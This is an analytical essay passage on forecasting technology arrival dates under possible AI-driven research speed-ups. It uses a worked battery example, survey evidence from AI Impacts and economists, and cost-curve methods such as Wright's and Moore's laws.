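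A second Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, sets a lower bar, including a conversation test and an old video game that one system must learn. Its median forecast has moved later. In March 2023 it was about two years away, and in July 2026 it was August 2028, again about two years away, even though models had improved enormously in between.

Part of the reason is probably the questions' detailed resolution criteria. A question resolves only when somebody shows one system meeting every condition, including mastery of a 1984 video game, which AI companies have little interest in demonstrating. The harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. The medians therefore combine a forecast of what AI can do in general with a forecast of when the last and most awkward condition will be met.

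### Why the two errors go together

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so forecasters who extrapolate from low scores can underestimate later gains. Suppose ability rises by the same amount every year, and the score follows a standard logistic curve that starts at 7 per cent, like MATH in 2021. The scores in the next five years might be 17, 35, 60, 80 and 92 per cent. A forecaster who sees the first gain of 10 points and expects the same every year predicts 57 per cent at the end, which is far too low even though ability rose steadily. AI companies also train their models for the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, which can raise scores faster than forecasters expected.

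Broad effects from AI depend on many separate advances. Suppose that replacing a researcher requires ten different abilities, and AI has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring each by 2030. If the chances are independent, the probability that it will have all ten by then is only 35 per cent. Someone who sees AI acquire seven or eight of them ahead of schedule is likely to expect the rest too soon. Simon and Newell picked chess because it seemed to need general intelligence, but Deep Blue won at chess without being able to do anything else.

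People must then put the finished system to use. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts this step separately in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of them. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044. The surprising revenue figures of 2025 show that adoption can also go faster than expected, though spending on AI reflects what customers hope to gain as well as what they get.

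### Dating a design explosion

Forecasts of when a design explosion will happen are subject to both errors. The first stage, AI that writes and tests training code, resembles a benchmark task because a computer can check much of the work, and forecasts for this kind of ability have mostly been too late. Choosing research directions is harder to score. The spread to factories and laboratories resembles the deployment of hydrogen and carbon capture, for which forecasts were too optimistic.

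A model that produces one date can also obscure the assumption that most affects it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable. Scott Alexander later found, in a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that she was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when they actually improved by about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet, which was an easy target by then, and she rounded even their rate down.

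The opposite error comes from extending a curve that already accelerates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, and the world has about eight billion people. The equation for AI research with r above 1 produces a curve of the same shape, so a precise date taken from it deserves the same suspicion.

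A forecaster can avoid some of this by giving each stage its own date and revising that date only on evidence about that stage. If AI solves a mathematics benchmark three years earlier than forecast, that is a good reason to expect automated programming sooner. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will choose research directions well, and almost no evidence about how soon a factory can build what the AI has designed.

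## How should a forecaster adjust the dates of other technologies?

After dating the stages of a design explosion, a forecaster has to work out how they change the expected date of a particular technology, such as a new kind of battery. Suppose engineers expect the battery in 2056 at today's pace, which leaves 30 years of work from 2026. By 2032 they will have done six years of it. If AI then triples the pace, the remaining 24 years of work take eight years and the battery arrives in 2040. If the pace rises only 1.5 times, the remaining work takes 16 years and the battery arrives in 2048.

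For a technology due in year D at the old pace, with work going k times as fast from year S, the calculation is

new date = S + (D − S)/k

No speed-up, however large, can bring the battery forward past 2032. Increasing the pace from 1.5 times to three times saves eight years, but increasing it from three times to ten saves less than six more. At three times the pace, the battery arrives eight months later for each year that the speed-up starts late.

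### Two dates and one median

Suppose the forecaster gives the threefold and 1.5-fold speed-ups a 50 per cent chance each. Other things can also shift the battery's arrival, so suppose that under either speed-up the forecast date has about a two-thirds chance of being right to within two years, with errors that follow a bell curve. The battery then has a 19 per cent chance of arriving within a year of 2040, the same chance of arriving within a year of 2048, and only a 6 per cent chance of arriving within a year of the median date, 2044.

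The distribution has two peaks, and the median, 2044, lies in the dip between them. A carmaker that plans a factory for 2044 will probably be about four years early or late. A forecaster who is sure of a twofold speed-up also gets 2044, so the same date can reflect two very different expectations. The median is also unstable, moving from 2046 to 2042 if the chance of the threefold speed-up rises from 40 to 60 per cent, even though neither peak moves.

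Both dates are more useful when published as conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated event happens, along with the probability of that event. For example, the battery arrives around 2040 if its development runs three times as fast from 2032 onward. People who disagree about AI can still agree on that forecast, and battery specialists can criticise it without having to predict AI.

### What the old date already includes

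A date "at today's pace" already includes the help engineers now get from computers. Suppose the cost of a battery has been falling by 10 per cent a year, and two of those ten percentage points come from simulation and automated testing, which improve every year. If computing keeps improving as before, the cost keeps falling by 10 per cent a year. A forecaster who adds two points for computing counts them twice, and predicts that the cost will fall to a quarter of today's level in 11 years instead of 13. A rate of 12 per cent would be right only if computing began to contribute four points instead of two.

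In practice it is hard to tell how much of a trend comes from computing. The nearest evidence concerns AI itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over a decade with half as much of one input. For computation, they imagined its price falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. They thought this would have reduced progress more than halving funding, researchers' effort, work on training data or progress in algorithms. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar, which is evidence against the idea that cheap computation drove most of the progress. Many respondents answered 0 or 100 per cent, so some may have misunderstood the question.

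The forecaster therefore needs to know how somebody arrived at 2056. If they extended a trend, the forecaster should move the date only if computing's contribution changes. If they already expected AI to help, the date needs no further adjustment. An enthusiast's date may be too early even for the old pace of progress. If the job needs 40 years of work at that pace instead of 30, the threefold speed-up gives 2043 and the 1.5-fold speed-up gives 2055, so the smaller speed-up barely offsets the enthusiast's underestimate.

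### A separate speed-up for each field

A threefold speed-up is a strong assumption for a physical product. By the project-time formula, AI would have to shorten steps that take up more than two-thirds of the remaining time. The table shows four technologies that would all arrive in 2056 at the old pace. From 2032, AI makes part of the remaining work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

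| Share of remaining work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 2037 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 2041 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2047 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2054 |

A large software project might belong in the top row, and a treatment whose safety can be judged only after years of use might belong in the bottom one. The battery project discussed earlier, in which design took 40 per cent of the time, belongs in the third row. A forecaster who applied a twofold speed-up to all four rows would date them all to 2044, which is about seven years too late for the top row and ten years too early for the bottom one.

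### Dates that contradict each other

The year in which the speed-up starts usually comes from a forecast about AI, and such forecasts can contradict one another. Portfolio reported that the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for AI that can do every task, but 2098 for AI that can do every occupation. If battery research becomes ten times as fast in 2042, the last 14 years of work take less than a year and a half, and the battery expected in 2056 arrives in 2043. If the speed-up starts in 2098, the battery still arrives in 2056.

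*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if an occupation is a complicated task, full automation should come no later than machines that can do every task. But in every round of the survey, respondents have predicted that full automation will come later. In the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they predicted machines that can do every task in 45 years and full automation in 122 years.

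The respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, 1,714 of them about tasks and 774 about occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder.
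- People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions ask only what would be feasible.

The same survey contains other contradictions. Respondents who gave the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Respondents also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but only 24 years to do every task better than people. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also use judgement when they fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves.

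A forecaster can catch such mistakes by listing all the dates in the order the events must logically happen. A forecast that AI will do every task by 2042 contradicts one that robots will first wire a house in 2050. It also helps to choose a start date more closely tied to the work in question. For the battery, this could be the year when AI can choose the next test and interpret the result as well as a specialist, which may come long before AI can do every task.

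### Extending cost curves

If a product is already being made, forecasters can use its past prices to find a trend and to measure how far forecasts from that trend tend to miss. They mainly use either a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, or Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

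Béla Nagy and colleagues compared formulas of this kind in 2013. According to their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error, on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5 per cent with each additional year forecast, so the error itself grew faster than the length of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to calculate the likely error in cost forecasts. They applied it to 53 technologies, whose costs fell exponentially but at different rates. In their model, the logarithm of cost falls by a certain average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. They tested the model by hindcasting, or making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies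 and forecast lengths followed the same distribution.

In the simplest version of such a model, where the shocks are independent, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error with variance

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from having measured the trend itself imperfectly, and it dominates in long forecasts. Suppose costs fall by 10 per cent a year with yearly shocks of about 10 per cent, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. A forecast 24 years ahead will then typically miss the cost by a factor of about two, so the date on which the cost reaches a given target is uncertain by about seven years either way.

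If the 24 years of battery work that remain in 2032 are this uncertain, a speed-up reduces the error by the same factor as the work, to about 2.3 years for the threefold speed-up and 4.6 years for the 1.5-fold one. The two peaks then become a sharp peak near 2040 and a long, almost flat shoulder around 2048. The median, about 2043, still doesn't show this shape, but it is less misleading than before.

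### Faster building and faster design

Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to tell apart in old data. When production grows at a steady rate, the total number of units ever made doubles at regular intervals, so both laws predict the same fall in cost every year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, and that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate.

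The two laws give different forecasts when production suddenly speeds up, as it would if AI and robots built factories faster. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, so faster production makes no difference. Under Wright's law, cost falls because producers learn from making the product, so it falls sooner if they make more of it sooner.

Suppose each doubling of a technology's total production cuts its cost by 20 per cent, and the total doubles every 2.6 years. Halving the cost then takes about three doublings, or eight years. If new factories make the total double twice as often, halving the cost takes about four years. Now suppose AI produces a design that is 20 per cent cheaper to make. That saves one doubling, or 2.6 years, however long AI took to design it. To match the effect of the new factories, AI would have to find another saving of the same size every 2.6 years.

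Wright's evidence fits this explanation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright's 1936 study of aircraft covered cheaper manufacturing of a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs. But forecasters now apply his law to products such as solar panels, whose designs changed greatly while production grew. Falling costs also increase sales, so growth in production is partly a result of lower costs rather than their cause. If AI kept improving designs while factories expanded at their old pace, Wright's law could underestimate how fast costs would fall.

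Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used these methods to forecast the cost of whole energy systems under three scenarios. They covered solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). The forecast costs depend on how much of each technology people install. In these forecasts, a rapid switch away from fossil fuels saves trillions of dollars compared with keeping them. In the 2021 version of the study, Way and colleagues also found that a slower transition costs more. A forecaster could account for AI in the same way, by estimating how many more batteries people would build with its help and then reading the cost from the curve.

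Such curves can also be more reliable than experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. That is worrying because experts' ranges too often fail to include the outcome, as *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes.

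Nearly all the cost forecasts that Meng and colleagues checked were too pessimistic, including those from the models. They think policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector probably explain this, so the errors don't by themselves show that computing sped up energy research. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports their warning that they studied a single period and that progress in one energy technology tends to go with progress in others. Their results therefore don't justify moving every forecast date earlier. For 2030, the models forecast lower costs for modular technologies, which consist of many small, similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

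A forecaster can't use cost curves to date a product that nobody has made yet. A battery that exists only as a promising material has no sales or price history, so the forecaster has to date its first working version by estimating the remaining work. Wright's law can then help estimate when the battery will be cheap enough for ordinary cars.

### Forecasts that depend on advanced AI

AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that it would then dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten". In 2023, the median answer among 298 respondents was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty years. The medians were the same in 2016 and 2022.

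Responses were more evenly split on a closely related question about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

These answers support a long gap between human-level AI and its effects on other technologies. If such AI arrives in 2042, the researchers' medians give a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold speed-up by 2044 and an 80 per cent chance by 2072. The battery is due in 2056, roughly halfway between those dates, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that human-level AI will bring it forward much. The stability of the medians is only weak evidence for them, because people like to answer in round numbers. Respondents may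 also have interpreted "technological improvement" differently. The question didn't ask about fields such as drugs and software separately, so the answers don't give a speed-up for each field.

Economists expect much less over a shorter period. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. They gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress, in which AI can run laboratories semi-autonomously.

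The study also asked how each scenario would affect the economy. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, participants expected moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 per cent a year. The contrast with the AI researchers is partly due to timing, since a discovery made in 2029 would hardly affect the economy by 2030. But the economists' answers also show that someone can accept that AI will do research very fast and still expect a modest effect on economic output.

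Other estimates of rapid progress are somewhat higher. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert puts the chance of a similar scenario by 2030 at 23 per cent, though a reader argues that the summary may misreport the panel's answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The survey predates METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

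These forecasts make a 50 per cent chance of a threefold speed-up look high for a physical product, although none of them is about batteries in 2032. If the forecaster instead gives 20 per cent to the threefold speed-up, 40 per cent to the 1.5-fold one and 40 per cent to no speed-up, the median moves to about 2049. The possible dates are still 2040, 2048 and 2056.

The forecaster can begin to tell these cases apart long before 2040. By 2034, two years after the speed-up is due to start, the engineers will have done 12 of the 30 years' worth of work in the fastest case, 9 in the middle case and 8 at the old pace. The forecaster would find it hard to distinguish 9 years' worth of work from 8, but should be able to recognize 12 if the engineers have agreed beforehand which prototypes and tests each stage must include.
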